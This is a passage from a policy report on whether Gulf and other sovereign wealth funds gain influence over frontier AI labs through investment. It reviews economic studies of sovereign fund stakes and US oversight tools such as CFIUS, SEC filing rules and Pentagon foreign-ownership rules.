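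The UK's Competition and Markets Authority examined whether Google had acquired "material influence" over Anthropic through their partnership. Material influence is the power to affect a company's commercial policy, and it requires less than control. In November 2024 the authority found that Google had not acquired it. Google had invested billions of dollars and supplied Anthropic with compute, but its shares carried no voting rights, and Anthropic also had Amazon as a supplier.

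The authority judged Microsoft differently, concluding in March 2025 that it had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019, when it first invested and became the lab's exclusive cloud supplier. It did not find that Microsoft had gone on to gain control, partly because OpenAI had come to rely less on it for compute. Both decisions fit the bargaining test, since a supplier has less influence over a customer that can go elsewhere.

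By this comparison, GIC and QIA seem to have little influence, because they mainly offer money that the labs can get from others. HUMAIN and G42's group of companies are more like the cloud providers, because they combine investment with data centres and contracts. They supply far less compute than Amazon or Microsoft, but a government can also change laws and grant permits, which a cloud company can't.

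### The critics and the labs' replies

No public document or press report shows a sovereign shareholder using its stake, or the promise of more money, to change a lab's decision about its models, safety or policy positions. OpenAI's lower valuation is a concession on price, and its work on a UAE chatbot was a response to a customer. Private pressure could exist without becoming public, but critics have not produced an example.

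Their argument is mostly about consistency. In *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, published by The Intercept, Biddle (2026) criticised an Anthropic policy paper that argued democracies must lead in AI. The paper warned at length about the Chinese government's use of AI for censorship and repression but didn't mention that Abu Dhabi, which Biddle describes as a repressive dictatorship, owns part of Anthropic. He concluded that the company was as "calculating and ethically flexible" as its competitors.

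Anthropic could have made the omission to avoid offending an investor, but it could also have done so because it sees China as the main rival of the United States, a view it held before it took Gulf money. Evidence that Anthropic had removed a passage about the Gulf, or had stopped opposing large data centres there after MGX invested, would make Biddle's case much stronger.

In his memo, Amodei had already answered the charge of hypocrisy by separating what he wanted every company to do from what Anthropic could realistically do alone. That explains why Anthropic took the money, but it doesn't remove the soft power he expected the money to bring. OpenAI has made a more positive case for its Gulf partnerships, saying that they spread AI in coordination with the US government and on the basis of "democratic values". If OpenAI agrees to build a chatbot that follows a monarchy's political line,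 it will be hard to reconcile that with democratic values.

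## What studies of sovereign funds show about influence

The frontier labs have had sovereign investors for only a few years, and most of the investment contracts are secret. But sovereign funds have bought minority stakes in other companies for decades, and economists have studied those investments. The studies mostly agree that the funds rarely help run foreign companies. They disagree on whether a company does worse with a state among its shareholders, and some find that contracts and political donations follow these investments.

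### How researchers look for influence

Researchers can't observe a fund's private talks with a company's managers, so they look for the changes that influence would cause. Their main difficulty is selection. Suppose a state fund buys 3% of Alder, the hypothetical AI lab, and a year later Alder opens an office in the fund's country. The fund may have asked for the office, or it may have bought the shares because it expected Alder to expand in the region, in which case the office would have opened anyway.

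The usual remedy is to compare companies that state funds invested in with similar companies that had no such investment. This works only if the two groups are alike in everything that matters, including things the funds knew and the researchers didn't.

| Measure | How it can miss influence | How selection can imitate influence |
|---|---|---|
| Share price when the purchase becomes public | Traders don't know the contract or what the fund asks for in private | Funds may choose large companies whose prices react less to any news |
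| Profits and growth in later years | A favour may be too small to show in the accounts | Funds may buy companies that were already in decline |
| New directors | Observers and private conversations leave no public trace | A company may offer a seat because it wants the fund's contacts |
| Contracts with the fund's country | The terms may be secret, or the favour may not be a contract | Funds may buy companies that were about to enter that market |
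| Political donations | Companies can also lobby informally | Funds may prefer companies that are becoming more active in politics |
| Patents in the fund's country | Trade secrets never appear in patents | The country may already have been investing in that technology |

### Share prices and later profits

Many of the studies use abnormal returns, which measure how far a share price moved beyond what would be expected from the wider market's movement. If a share normally moves in line with the market and rises 3% on a day when the market rises 1%, its abnormal return is 2%. Prices usually rise when a large investor buys in, partly because traders expect the investor to monitor the managers.

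Share prices rise less when a sovereign fund buys a stake than when a private investor does. Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson (2015), in *The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount*, compared 1,018 purchases of shares in listed companies by 19 sovereign funds between 1980 and 2012 with 5,975 such purchases by private financial firms from the same countries. Over the three days around the announcement, the average abnormal return was 0.84% for the sovereign funds and 4.82% for the private buyers. Much of the gap arose because sovereign funds chose larger and more profitable companies. After adjusting for such differences, the researchers still found a gap of 1.31 percentage points, worth about $60 million per purchase.

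This discount could arise because traders fear that a government will use the company for political ends, or because they expect the fund to be so passive that managers can slack off. If passivity were the cause, the discount should shrink when a fund takes a board seat, but it was larger in those cases. It was also larger when funds under tight government control bought larger stakes. In the three years after the investment, profitability and sales growth also fell compared with companies that had private buyers. Bortolotti and colleagues concluded that political influence lowers a company's value.

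The price reaction shows only what traders feared. The later fall in profits is better evidence of actual harm, but banking crises may explain part of it. Nearly half of the sovereign purchases took place during a banking crisis, compared with 4% of the private ones. The researchers controlled for crises, but their adjustment may not fully remove so large a difference.

Kotter and Lel (2011), in *Friends or Foes*, had reached the milder conclusion that sovereign funds resemble passive institutional investors. They collected 503 purchases by sovereign funds from 1980 to 2009 and could use 417 of them. Share prices rose around the announcement, but the purchases had no substantial long-run effect on the companies' performance or governance. The funds tended to pick large companies in financial difficulty, and more transparent funds had a greater effect on a company's value.

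The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies used different comparison groups. Kotter and Lel compared the companies' later performance with that of similar companies, while Bortolotti and colleagues compared it with that of companies a private investor had bought into. If private investors improve the companies they buy into, a company with a state shareholder can perform as well as similar companies and still do worse than those with a new private investor.

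In *Sovereign wealth funds investment choices and implications*, Fernandes (2011) used data on about 8,000 companies in 58 countries from 2002 to 2007 and found higher valuations at companies with sovereign shareholders. This is weak evidence that the funds helped, since they may prefer companies that investors already value highly. Fernandes also described how a fund might steer a company's strategy, for example by inviting it to build factories in the fund's home country.

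The fund's home government also matters. *Taming Leviathan* (Bortolotti, Fotak and Loss, 2019) studied 900 of these purchases and found a discount of 1.57 percentage points for funds from autocracies and 1.12 for funds from democracies. Funds from autocracies could reduce their discount by signalling that they would be passive, for instance by buying small stakes or investing through subsidiaries. When a fund came from a democracy, traders preferred signs that it would be an active owner. Funds from autocracies were less likely to send the passive signals, although they had more to gain from them.

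MGX's lab stakes have several features that the 2019 study treats as signs of passivity. They are small, they are in foreign companies, and MGX usually buys alongside private investors. But the study also counts independent directors on a fund's board as protection against political interference, and MGX's chairman is the UAE's national security adviser.

### Board seats and weak oversight

In the 2015 study, sovereign funds took a board seat in 9% of their purchases, while private buyers took one in 25% of similar purchases. For foreign companies, the figures were 7% and 29%. At home, the funds took seats in 30% of cases, more often than private buyers did. The funds evidently find board seats useful but hold back abroad, probably because a seat would provoke foreign politicians and regulators.

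Four of the 19 funds have since bought shares in frontier labs. The political control score in the table comes from a 2008 rating of how independent each fund's managers were from their government. A score of 3 means the most government control.

| Fund | Purchases in the study | Average stake | Purchases with a board seat | Political control score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QIA | 66 | 11.0% | 9.9% | 3 |
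| Mubadala | 16 | 33.8% | 0% | 2.5 |
| Temasek | 196 | 19.1% | 5.9% | 1 |
| GIC | 102 | 7.0% | 3.7% | 1 |
| Norway's fund, for comparison | 402 | 0.3% | 0% | 0 |

The sample does not include PIF and predates MGX. Mubadala took no board seats even though its average stake was a third of the company, so a fund's absence from a lab's board is not unusual. Mubadala's record is also a poor guide to what a related fund will do, since MGX has a seat on the board of TikTok's American venture.

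The best evidence against the passive view comes from Dewenter, Han and Malatesta (2010), in *Firm values and sovereign wealth fund investments*. Their main tests used 227 purchases and 45 sales from 1997 to 2008. Share prices rose when a fund bought and fell when it sold. The gain grew with the size of the stake, then shrank. The researchers interpret this as a trade-off, because a state owner can monitor managers and lobby for the company but can also take value out of it.

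They also found that slightly more than half of the companies later had at least one event that suggested monitoring or influence by the fund, and concluded that sovereign funds are often active investors. How much weight this deserves depends on how often the same events happen at companies without a state shareholder, since large companies often replace directors and deal with governments. Bortolotti and colleagues doubted that sovereign funds are active on average, because the funds took few board seats.

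A state investor's passivity can itself harm a company. Chen, El Ghoul and colleagues (2022), in *The corporate governance consequences of small shareholdings*, studied sovereign funds' purchases of stakes in foreign listed companies in 43 countries from 2002 to 2015. Using a method called difference-in-differences, they compared the change in each company's governance score with the change at companies in which no sovereign fund had invested. Scores fell by 3.4% on average after a sovereign fund bought a stake, and the effect came entirely from small stakes. The companies also managed their reported earnings more and invested less efficiently.

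Chen and colleagues think managers take advantage of a shareholder that doesn't monitor them. This explanation fits the small stakes well, since a fund that interfered should do more damage with a large stake. So a passive stake may protect a company from a foreign government but leave its managers with less supervision than another investor would provide.

### Contracts and political donations

Abu Dhabi's dealings with General Electric (GE) show that a very small stake can come with a large commercial project. Mubadala announced in 2009 that it owned about 0.6% of GE and intended to become one of its ten largest shareholders. In 2010 the two companies set up a finance business, Mubadala GE Capital, each committing the same amount of capital. The business was supposed to help develop Abu Dhabi's financial sector and train its citizens. Moody's later judged its profitability modest.

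Bortolotti and colleagues believe that GE gave Abu Dhabi the venture in return for capital and put the emirate's development ahead of its own shareholders. This is an inference, since a modest profit could also come from an honest mistake. The case still resembles the labs' situation more closely than most of the data do. Mubadala is a founding partner of MGX, its stake was under 1%, and any influence it had came from its money rather than its votes.

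Such dealings can also benefit the company. Sojli and Tham's *Foreign political connections* (2017) found that politically connected foreign shareholders raised the value of listed companies and gave them better access to foreign markets. Government contracts were a main reason. Their earlier paper, *The Impact of Foreign Government Investments* (2011), studied large sovereign investments in American companies where the fund intended to engage with management, and linked part of the gain in value to contracts from the funds' home countries.

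These results come from large, active shareholders, so they don't show what a passive 1% stake would bring. But they suggest that companies have reasons of their own to please a state investor. When OpenAI signs contracts in Abu Dhabi while UAE funds consider investing, both sides may be doing what companies and state shareholders have often found profitable. Someone who saw only the contracts couldn't tell whether OpenAI had given something up to get them.

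#### Donations after Citizens United

In 2010 the US Supreme Court's Citizens United ruling gave companies much more freedom to spend on elections. Foreigners still could not contribute, but a foreign fund could buy shares in an American company that did. *Sovereign wealth fund investments and the US political process* (Calluzzo, Dong and Godsell, 2017) tested whether sovereign funds did this. It combined campaign finance records with data on investments made between 2005 and 2014 by funds from eight countries, including Qatar, Singapore and the UAE.

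After the ruling, the funds became more likely to buy into politically active companies. The shift was strongest in industries that CFIUS watches closely, where the probability of such an investment rose by 23 percentage points, according to a university summary on Newswise. Companies' political contributions also increased almost threefold after a sovereign purchase, relative to a control group. The researchers called this some of the first evidence consistent with political motives for sovereign investment in the United States.

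The court's decision had nothing to do with the funds, so the change in what they bought is fairly convincing evidence about which companies they chose. The rise in contributions is weaker evidence that they influenced those companies. If a fund looks for companies that are about to become politically active, their donations will rise after it buys, even if it never asks for anything. The results also don't show that the money supported causes the fund's government favoured.

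Diplomatic relations also affect the funds' purchases. *Leviathan as Foreign Investor*, a study that the GDELT Project summarises, examined more than 5,800 cross-border acquisitions by sovereign funds and private firms. Conflict between the buyer's country and the target's held back sovereign funds more than private firms, and good relations helped sovereign funds more. The data can't separate a fund's reluctance to invest from a host country's reluctance to let it in. Either way, a lab that relies on Gulf money for its next round also depends on relations between the Gulf and Washington.

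### Technology and private companies

Most of this research covers listed companies in older industries. Only 64 of the 1,018 purchases in the 2015 study were in technology. Sovereign funds have since moved heavily into private companies, which have no daily share price for researchers to study.

Bill Megginson, a co-author of the 2015 study, reviewed the research on sovereign funds and concluded that they want high future returns rather than political influence, according to Research Features' *Seizing the future* (2024). He noted that they often invest through private equity firms, which make the management decisions, and that they generally don't use their shares to influence companies. He said they have moved into technology because the sector has grown and they can wait years for a profit.

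A fund's purchase of technology shares doesn't show its motive, because a state that wanted technology would buy the same companies as one that wanted returns. Megginson also recommends private equity firms partly because direct purchases by sovereign funds provoke political hostility, so a fund that invests through these firms may be trying to calm critics as well as to stay passive. He says that sovereign funds have made far more of their foreign share purchases through such firms over the past decade. But OMFIF's *Sovereign funds are becoming the new venture capitalists* (2025) describes sovereign funds that look for start-ups themselves, invest earlier and set up their own venture arms. It counts MGX's 2024 investment in OpenAI as part of this trend.

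The most relevant evidence on technology concerns corporate investors rather than state funds. *Cross-border venture capital and reverse technology flows* (Akcigit, Ates and colleagues, 2024) covers 344 foreign corporations from 32 countries that invested in American start-ups between 1976 and 2015. Countries tended to invest in technologies where they lagged behind the United States.

The researchers then compared a country's patents in a technology it had invested in for the first time with its patents in another field where it had been equally active but had never invested. After the investment, patent applications rose 17% more in the first field, and citations of patents in that field rose 31% more. The two fields had shown no significant difference in the five years before. The effect was larger where patents depended on basic research and especially large for Chinese investors, although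 the sample of Chinese investors was small. The investing corporations also more often cited the patents of start-ups they had bought into.

Akcigit and colleagues warn that these are correlations. A country that has decided to catch up in a technology may invest abroad and spend more on research at home in the same year. Still, the investors probably learned something, given the similar trends before the investment and the citations of particular start-ups.

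HUMAIN resembles these corporate investors more than GIC does, because it builds its own models and could use what it learned. The study doesn't show which rights the corporations had, so we can't tell whether a stake without technical access would have had the same effect. Patents would also be a poor way to detect a leak from a frontier lab. Labs usually keep their most valuable training methods secret, and a company that had improperly obtained them would be unlikely to describe them in a patent application.

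### PIF's seat at Uber and Norway's open votes

PIF's investment in Uber shows what a sovereign fund could get from a private, founder-run technology company. In June 2016 PIF paid $3.5 billion for a stake that Wamda's *Saudi fund takes 5% stake in Uber for $3.5B* (2016) put at 5%. *Uber Raises $3.5 Billion From Saudi Arabia* (Kokalitcheva, 2016) reported that PIF's managing director, Yasir Al-Rumayyan, joined Uber's board as part of the deal.

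Uber needed money for an expensive fight with its Chinese rival Didi, which had just received $1 billion from Apple. According to BloombergQuint's *The Inside Story of How Uber Got Into Business*, PIF's main request was the board seat, and Uber agreed. Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, also used the deal to increase his power in the company. A founder and a state investor can therefore both gain from a deal at the expense of the other shareholders.

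PIF reported holding the same 72.8 million Uber shares from mid-2019 to September 2026, according to HoldingsIntel's *Public Investment Fund in Uber Technologies*. Turqi Alnowaiser, a PIF deputy governor, has been an Uber director since November 2023 and serves on the audit committee, according to Fintool's *Turqi Alnowaiser*. Uber classes him as independent under stock exchange rules, but those rules mainly concern a director's ties to the company, not to a foreign government. He was one of ten board nominees in 2026, according to Quartr's *Uber Technologies (UBER) Proxy filing summary* (2026), and shareholders approved every proposal that May.

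PIF's trading is about as passive as a shareholder's can be, but one of its senior officials sits on a board that oversees Uber's work on AI, self-driving cars and data privacy. None of these accounts describes PIF using the seat to change a decision. A study that measured only purchases and sales would miss the access that the seat gives PIF.

Norway's fund, by contrast, owns small stakes in thousands of companies, takes no board seats and publishes how it votes, so anyone can see what it wants from a company. It does try to influence managers, but through votes that every other shareholder also has. The law article *Sovereign Investing and Corporate Governance* (2013) argues that small stakes don't prevent activism, since many pension funds with similar stakes are active shareholders.

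Norway's purchases also pull down the 2015 study's average return. Norway made 402 of the 1,018 purchases, and the researchers usually dated them by its quarterly filings, when traders had little reason to react to a 0.3% stake. Without Norway, the average abnormal return for sovereign purchases rises from 0.84% to 2.38%, still about half the figure for private investors. Chief Investment Officer's *When (and Where) Activist Investing Goes Wrong* reports that the researchers found no negative effects from Norway's investments.

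A rule that treated voting as the main sign of influence would therefore catch Norway's fund but miss Mubadala's venture with GE. Private requests for a factory or a data centre are harder to check than open votes because they may never become public.

### How far the results apply to the labs

The findings on large stakes and board seats apply least to the labs. The median purchase in the 2015 study, excluding Norway, was 7.8% of a company, and the harm was greatest where politicised funds bought larger stakes and joined the board. Sovereign stakes in the labs mostly range from a fraction of 1% to 3%, and the funds have no known directors on the labs' boards. Founders or special bodies also hold the decisive votes at the labs, and few of the companies studied are likely to have given them as much control.

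The finding on weak oversight also matters less where founders have control. At an ordinary company, a passive state fund takes the place of a shareholder who might have helped replace bad managers. At Anthropic or SpaceX, that shareholder couldn't have outvoted the founders anyway, so the lab loses less supervision by selling to a passive fund.

The evidence on contracts and technology applies better to the labs, because investors don't need voting rights to get contracts or learn about technology. Mubadala owned 0.6% of GE when the two set up a joint venture, and corporate investors seem to have learned from start-ups they didn't control. According to the 2019 study, politicians are likely to interfere less in foreign companies because they have no regulatory power over them. That argument may be weaker for the labs, because a lab that trains models in Saudi Arabia or Abu Dhabi gives the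 local government regulatory power over part of its business.

Researchers would have trouble detecting influence at a lab with the usual methods. OpenAI has no public share price. Anthropic has had one only since November 2026, and its shares rose 17% on the first day, which would hide an effect of 1 or 2 percentage points. State funds also tend to buy in the same rounds as dozens of private investors, so it is hard to attribute a later change to any one investor. Three labs are too few for statistical analysis.

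The averages are also a poor guide to rare events. If sovereign funds behaved passively in 99 purchases out of 100 and obtained a secret training method through the other, a study of profits or board seats would probably class them as passive investors. That description would be fair enough for someone deciding whether to buy shares alongside them, but a government worried about the security of frontier models would care mostly about the purchase that gave a fund the training method.

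## Checking that a holder stays passive, and stricter terms

A state fund can buy shares in a lab on passive terms and, a year later, ask for more than those terms allow. If CFIUS reviewed the purchase and set conditions, government agencies check that the parties keep to them. But if the stake was passive from the start, CFIUS had nothing to review, and no agency has the job of checking that it stays passive.

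### What can change after the purchase

A new right can bring an old stake under review, as when the state fund in the earlier example gained an observer seat at Alder, the hypothetical lab. The parties can't delay a mandatory filing by spreading a deal over several steps, because the Treasury Department's rules treat such a deal as complete on the first date when a transfer of shares or a change in rights makes it reviewable.

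A change of purpose alone usually doesn't give CFIUS power to act. Suppose a state fund owns 2% of Alder with ordinary votes, and its government then decides to build its own AI models. The fund loses the 10% exception for passive investors, but 2% of the votes without special rights is still not control, so CFIUS could not act even though it would have a new reason to worry about the fund.

CFIUS might gain that power if Alder began briefing the fund's engineers on a critical technology. But if nobody amended a contract, lawyers could argue about whether the fund's rights had changed.

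CFIUS can also review an arrangement that the parties designed to evade it. Three Gulf state funds agreed to help finance Paramount's bid for the media company Warner Bros. Discovery. Paramount told investors that the deal was outside CFIUS's jurisdiction because the funds had given up their governance rights, including board seats. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office replied in a letter that the 2018 law would still cover the investment if the parties had structured it to avoid a review.

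This argument would go too far if applied to every fund that turns down a board seat, because the rules deliberately exempt stakes without such rights. It is much stronger when a fund formally gives up a right but keeps the access in practice.

### Deals that nobody filed

A team at the Treasury looks for foreign investments that the parties didn't report. In 2025 CFIUS identified thousands of possible cases, investigated 90 of them, opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for a filing in nine. In two other cases the parties filed after officials contacted them but before a formal request. CFIUS opened fewer inquiries than the year before, probably because a government shutdown disrupted its work for about a month and a half, according to Clifford Chance's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

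CFIUS got its leads from other agencies, public tips, classified reporting, the press, Congress, commercial databases and some of the parties themselves. Most of these sources are more likely to reveal a purchase than a later change. The press covers a lab's funding round but not a private briefing or the arrival of a new observer, so CFIUS would probably need a tip or an intelligence report to learn of either.

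CFIUS's power to call in a deal never expires, as HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) points out. But a late review can't take back information an investor has already obtained. *Strengthening Transparency, Eligibility, and Jurisdictional Scope in Foreign Investment Reviews* (Swift and Soh, 2026) gives the example of Wright USA, an insurer whose customers included CIA and FBI officials. The Chinese group Fosun bought it in 2015 and gained access to personal information on tens of thousands of these officials before CFIUS examined the purchase.

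When CFIUS sets conditions, they can be much stricter than ordinary passive terms. It may require a voting trust, in which trustees vote the foreign investor's shares. It may also restrict communication between the company and the investor, or require government approval before the investor gains any more shares or rights. The approval requirement would address an investor that decides after the purchase that it wants more influence.

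Checking that a holder stays passive is harder. Agencies made 40 site visits in 2025, when CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions, so at most about one in six received a visit. During visits, officials interview executives and staff, inspect records and test who can get into buildings and computer systems. Companies also submit reports, and some have outside auditors.

Officials may check for years on a fund that asked for an observer seat and accepted conditions. But only the lab watches a fund that asked for nothing, and the lab may want that fund's money in the next round.

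### A forced sale at Rain AI

The best-known case of CFIUS removing a Gulf state investor from an AI company involved Rain AI, a Silicon Valley start-up that designed chips inspired by the brain. Prosperity7, a $1 billion venture fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco, was a lead investor when Rain raised $25 million in 2022. Sam Altman of OpenAI had also invested in it.

CFIUS told Prosperity7 to undo its investment in Rain sometime in the year before November 2023, according to anonymous sources in Bloomberg News' *US Compels Saudi Fund to Exit AI Chip Startup Backed by Altman* (2023). The fund sold its shares to Grep VC, a Silicon Valley investor. The companies and Altman did not respond to Bloomberg, and CFIUS would not discuss the case. The public therefore doesn't know how much of Rain the fund owned, whether it had a board role or technical access, or whether the parties had filed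 the deal themselves.

Bloomberg connected the sale to American concern about Gulf funds with close ties to China. *Thicker Than Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, 2025) reports that in May 2024 Prosperity7 became the only foreign investor in Zhipu AI, a Chinese start-up. Supporters of the forced sale could take this as proof that the concern was justified. But the sale may also have made Chinese companies more attractive to Prosperity7 by showing that its American investments weren't safe.

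Rain is only a partial guide to what could happen at a frontier lab. Advanced chip designs are more clearly a critical technology than AI models, and a lead investor in a $25 million round can expect more access than a fund with 1% of Anthropic. US policy towards the Gulf has also changed. Aramco, whose fund had to give up its stake in Rain, will indirectly own part of SpaceX if it completes its planned purchase of a stake in HUMAIN.

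### The America First Investment Policy

President Trump's *Memorandum on America First Investment Policy* (February 2025) sets out the current approach. It promises to restrict investors linked to China and to make investment easier for allies, "some of whom have tremendous sovereign wealth funds". Restrictions on a foreign investor would ease as the investor shows more distance from China and other adversaries.

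Under the memorandum, passive investment from "all foreign persons" is welcome. This includes non-controlling stakes and shares that carry no votes, board seats or other governance rights, and that give the holder no managerial influence, no part in substantive decisions and no non-public access to technology or products.

This description is narrower than the CFIUS rules, which allow a passive investor to vote. MGX's Anthropic shares from the public offering carry votes, so they don't fit the description, although the word "include" leaves room for other kinds of passive stake. The reference to managerial influence could cover a fund that steers a lab with the promise of future money. But the memorandum creates no enforceable rights and did not itself amend the regulations, so CFIUS still needs one of the usual grounds to review such a fund.

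Another part of the policy fits passive stakes badly. The memorandum says that conditions on foreign investments should generally be concrete steps that a company can finish within a set time, instead of "perpetual and expensive compliance obligations". A company can finish moving its servers or selling a subsidiary, but it has to keep an investor away from its training methods for as long as the investor owns the shares.

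### A fast track for vetted investors

The memorandum also called for a faster process for investors from allied and partner countries. The Treasury announced its Known Investor Program in May 2025 and has been testing it with some of the investors who file most often, whose names it keeps confidential. Fitzgerald (2026), in *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*, reports that Chris Pilkerton, the Treasury official responsible, expected the full programme to start early in 2027.

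A participating investor would answer a long questionnaire before it had any particular deal to file. CFIUS would then already know its owners, managers and foreign ties when a deal arrived. The Treasury Department's *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) lists draft conditions for joining, among them these:

- The investor has submitted at least three deals to CFIUS in the past three years and expects to submit another within 12 months.
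- CFIUS has not notified it of a material false statement or a material breach of conditions in the past five years.
- No adversary government owns more than 10% of it or can appoint one of its directors.
- None of its directors or officers is a national of an adversary country or mainly based in one.
- To the best of its knowledge, it doesn't use equipment from companies on certain US restricted lists.

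The equipment condition could be a problem for some Gulf investors. The Chinese company Huawei is on one of those lists, so a fund with Huawei equipment in its own network would not qualify.

#### The case for speed

Over the past five years, CFIUS has approved more than 90% of the deals it reviewed, and about 70% in the first stage. But CSIS's *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS* reports that some advisers tell companies to allow five or six months for the whole process. A lab that can raise money from private investors in a few weeks has little reason to wait that long for a state fund.

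According to Semafor's *Gulf funds may be getting their wish for fast-track US deals*, PIF's governor, Yasir Al-Rumayyan, has complained that restrictions kept his fund from investing much more in the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations supported a fast track because the system was not built for a large increase in foreign investment and the 2018 law had already raised investors' legal costs and lengthened their waits. A faster process for familiar investors would also give officials more time for risky deals and for the thousands of deals that nobody filed.

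But the benefit to the labs may be small. A stake with no control, technical access or board role needs no review, so a faster review would not save the buyer time. A fund that made only such investments might never file anything, and would fail to meet the condition of three filings in three years. The fast track would mainly help a sovereign investor that wanted more than a passive stake, such as an observer seat at OpenAI.

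#### The worry about trusted investors

CFIUS judges a deal by the threat from the investor, the vulnerability of the American business, and the harm the two could cause together. The fast track assesses only the investor in advance. GIC, for instance, could have a clean record and still gain access to a technology that the US government wanted to keep in the United States.

CFIUS says the programme affects neither its jurisdiction nor the process set by law, and the Treasury Department says joining guarantees no particular outcome. But CSIS reports that some commenters on the plan asked for participants' future deals to be presumed less risky. If the Treasury agreed, CFIUS would begin to rely on an investor's reputation instead of scrutinising what it was buying.

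Some of the draft questions would be good tests of whether an investor stays passive. The Treasury wants to know how often the investor has used a veto in the past five years, how its board representatives pass on what they learn, and whether it bought more shares or rights after CFIUS cleared an earlier deal. But the questions about vetoes and access to information cover only the investor's "portfolio companies", which the draft defines as companies in which it holds at least 5% of the votes or economic interest. MGX would have to answer them about TikTok's American business, where it owns 15%, but probably not about Anthropic. A lower threshold for companies that develop frontier models would fix this with little extra burden.

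Swift and Soh, of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, have a different objection. They argue that secret ownership is a bigger problem than slow approvals, and that a voluntary programme collects information only from investors willing to give it. They also want to exclude investors from countries that help American adversaries avoid sanctions, and they mention intermediaries in Singapore. If it applied to whole countries, that rule could shut out GIC and Temasek, which have some of the best reputations among sovereign investors.

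The programme's origins have also raised suspicion. During the Biden administration, CFIUS scrutinised Gulf funds because of their ties to China. In May 2025, officials discussed giving fast-track status to Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE, according to people cited by Advisor Perspectives (2025). Covington's *Reflections on CFIUS and US National Security and Foreign Investment Regulation* (2025) also expected allied countries' sovereign funds to take part.

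A report by the Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee notes that the UAE had reportedly lobbied for faster approvals. The Treasury announced the fast track less than a week after MGX's $2 billion deal involving Binance and the Trump family's crypto company. The timing is weak evidence of a bargain, because the President had ordered a fast track more than two months earlier.

### Public reports above 5%

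Once a lab has listed, securities law adds a separate check. An investor that acquires more than 5% of a class of voting shares must normally file a Schedule 13D with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) within five business days. This public form covers the source of the money, the investor's plans for the company and any contracts it has about the shares. An investor with less than 20% may instead file the much shorter Schedule 13G if it certifies that its holding has neither the purpose nor the effect of changing or influencing control of the company.

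In February 2025 the SEC's staff explained what conduct can disqualify an investor from using the short form. An investor may tell managers its views and how those views affect its votes. It may be disqualified if it pressures them to make a specific change, for instance by saying or implying that it will oppose the company's board candidates unless they agree. BlackRock and Vanguard, two of the world's largest investment managers, briefly paused their meetings with companies while they worked out what the guidance meant.

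Suppose Alder is now listed and a state fund owns 6% of its voting shares. The fund may tell Alder's chief executive that a data centre in its country would be a good investment. If it adds that it will vote against two directors unless Alder builds one, it probably has to switch to the long form within five business days, and it can't vote or buy more shares until ten days after it files. The case is less clear if the fund only hints that it won't buy shares in Alder's next sale, because the staff's examples all concern votes.

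An investor that acquired its shares before the company listed, and has bought no more than 2% of the class in any twelve months since, can generally use the short form, Schedule 13G, without certifying that it is passive. Founders often rely on this, and a sovereign fund that bought in a private round could too.

The sovereign investors in the labs don't have to choose between the forms, because none is known to own 5% of a voting class. OpenAI is still private, so its shareholders don't have to file either one, however large their stakes.

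Congress could instead require foreign states to report stakes of 1% or more. The paperwork would cost a large fund almost nothing, and the public would learn the size of stakes it now has to estimate from profits and press reports. But the fund might dislike revealing its trades, and a report about shares would still not cover a government's contracts with the lab.

### Suspending a state's votes

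The law professors Ronald Gilson and Curtis Milhaupt proposed a more direct remedy in 2008, after sovereign funds had bought large stakes in struggling American banks. Under their plan, a share in an American company would lose its vote when a state-controlled investor bought it and regain the vote when the investor sold it to a private buyer.

The idea is clever because it separates investors by motive without regulators having to work out what each fund wants. A fund that wants only a financial return gives up a vote it had no plans to use, and can still sell at the full price because the next owner gets the vote back. But a fund that wants to influence the company loses one way of doing so.

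Anthropic's Class N shares already work in much the same way for its business partners, who have no vote on the shares, though an unaffiliated buyer generally gets one. A lab could put sovereign investors on these terms by selling them similar shares, without waiting for Congress to act.

Suspension would have little effect at the labs. At Anthropic, for example, it would matter mainly if the founders were split or lost their special share. It would matter more at a company without a controlling shareholder, where a few percent can decide a close vote.

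Richard Epstein and Amanda Rose, also law professors, argued in 2009 that governments should go slowly in regulating sovereign funds, because the funds had done no proven harm and existing law could deal with any that did. Suspending voting rights would also stop funds such as Norway's from voting openly, and leave them to make their case in private. It could worsen the weak oversight that researchers have found at companies with small sovereign stakes.

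The rule would also have to specify how it treats investment funds. A test based on who controls the buyer would suspend the votes on shares that MGX bought with private investors' money, but would let an American fund manager vote shares bought with a foreign state's money. The second result is reasonable if the manager is independent of the state, but somebody would have to check. No version of the rule would limit a government's power to withhold money or electricity.

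### The Pentagon's rules for classified work

The Pentagon's test of foreign ownership, control or influence, which the senators raised in their letter about SpaceX, is broader than the CFIUS tests. A company fails it if a foreign interest has power over its management that could expose classified information or harm classified contracts, in the definition quoted by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren. The company then can't get or keep its security clearance until it has dealt with the problem. The usual remedy depends on how much power the foreign investor has:

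| Foreign investor's position | Usual remedy |
|---|---|
| Minority stake, no right to a board seat | The board formally resolves to keep the investor away from classified information |
| Minority stake with a right to a board seat | A security control agreement, with cleared American directors who oversee security |
| Control of the company | A special security agreement, with stricter limits and more independent directors |
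| Control, where the company needs the most sensitive information | A voting trust or proxy agreement, under which cleared American citizens take over most of the owner's powers |

The most useful part of these rules for judging sovereign investors is a questionnaire called Standard Form 328. Its question about whether foreigners own 5% or more of any class of the company's shares would again miss the sovereign stakes in the labs. But other questions cover the company's debts to foreigners, its contracts with them, and whether any single foreign customer provides 5% or more of its revenue. These questions cover much of the bargaining power that the CFIUS rules leave out.

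SpaceX does classified work, including spy satellites for the National Reconnaissance Office. HUMAIN's stake of about 0.25% is far too small to appear on the form as ownership, but xAI's contract with HUMAIN for a Saudi data centre should probably be listed under foreign agreements. The senators also point to a law that obliges the Pentagon to require reports from certain contractors and examine them, so the Pentagon may not have to rely only on SpaceX's own answers.

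A lab without a clearance of its own is outside these rules, even if it sells its models to a cleared company that serves classified users. Extending the full system to every frontier lab would be expensive because cleared directors and security officers are scarce and the labs employ many foreign researchers. The remedies protect classified information, so they would do nothing if a foreign government asked a lab to change a chatbot's political line. Having the labs answer only the form's questions about revenue, debt and contracts would be cheaper.

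### Voluntary principles and published agreements

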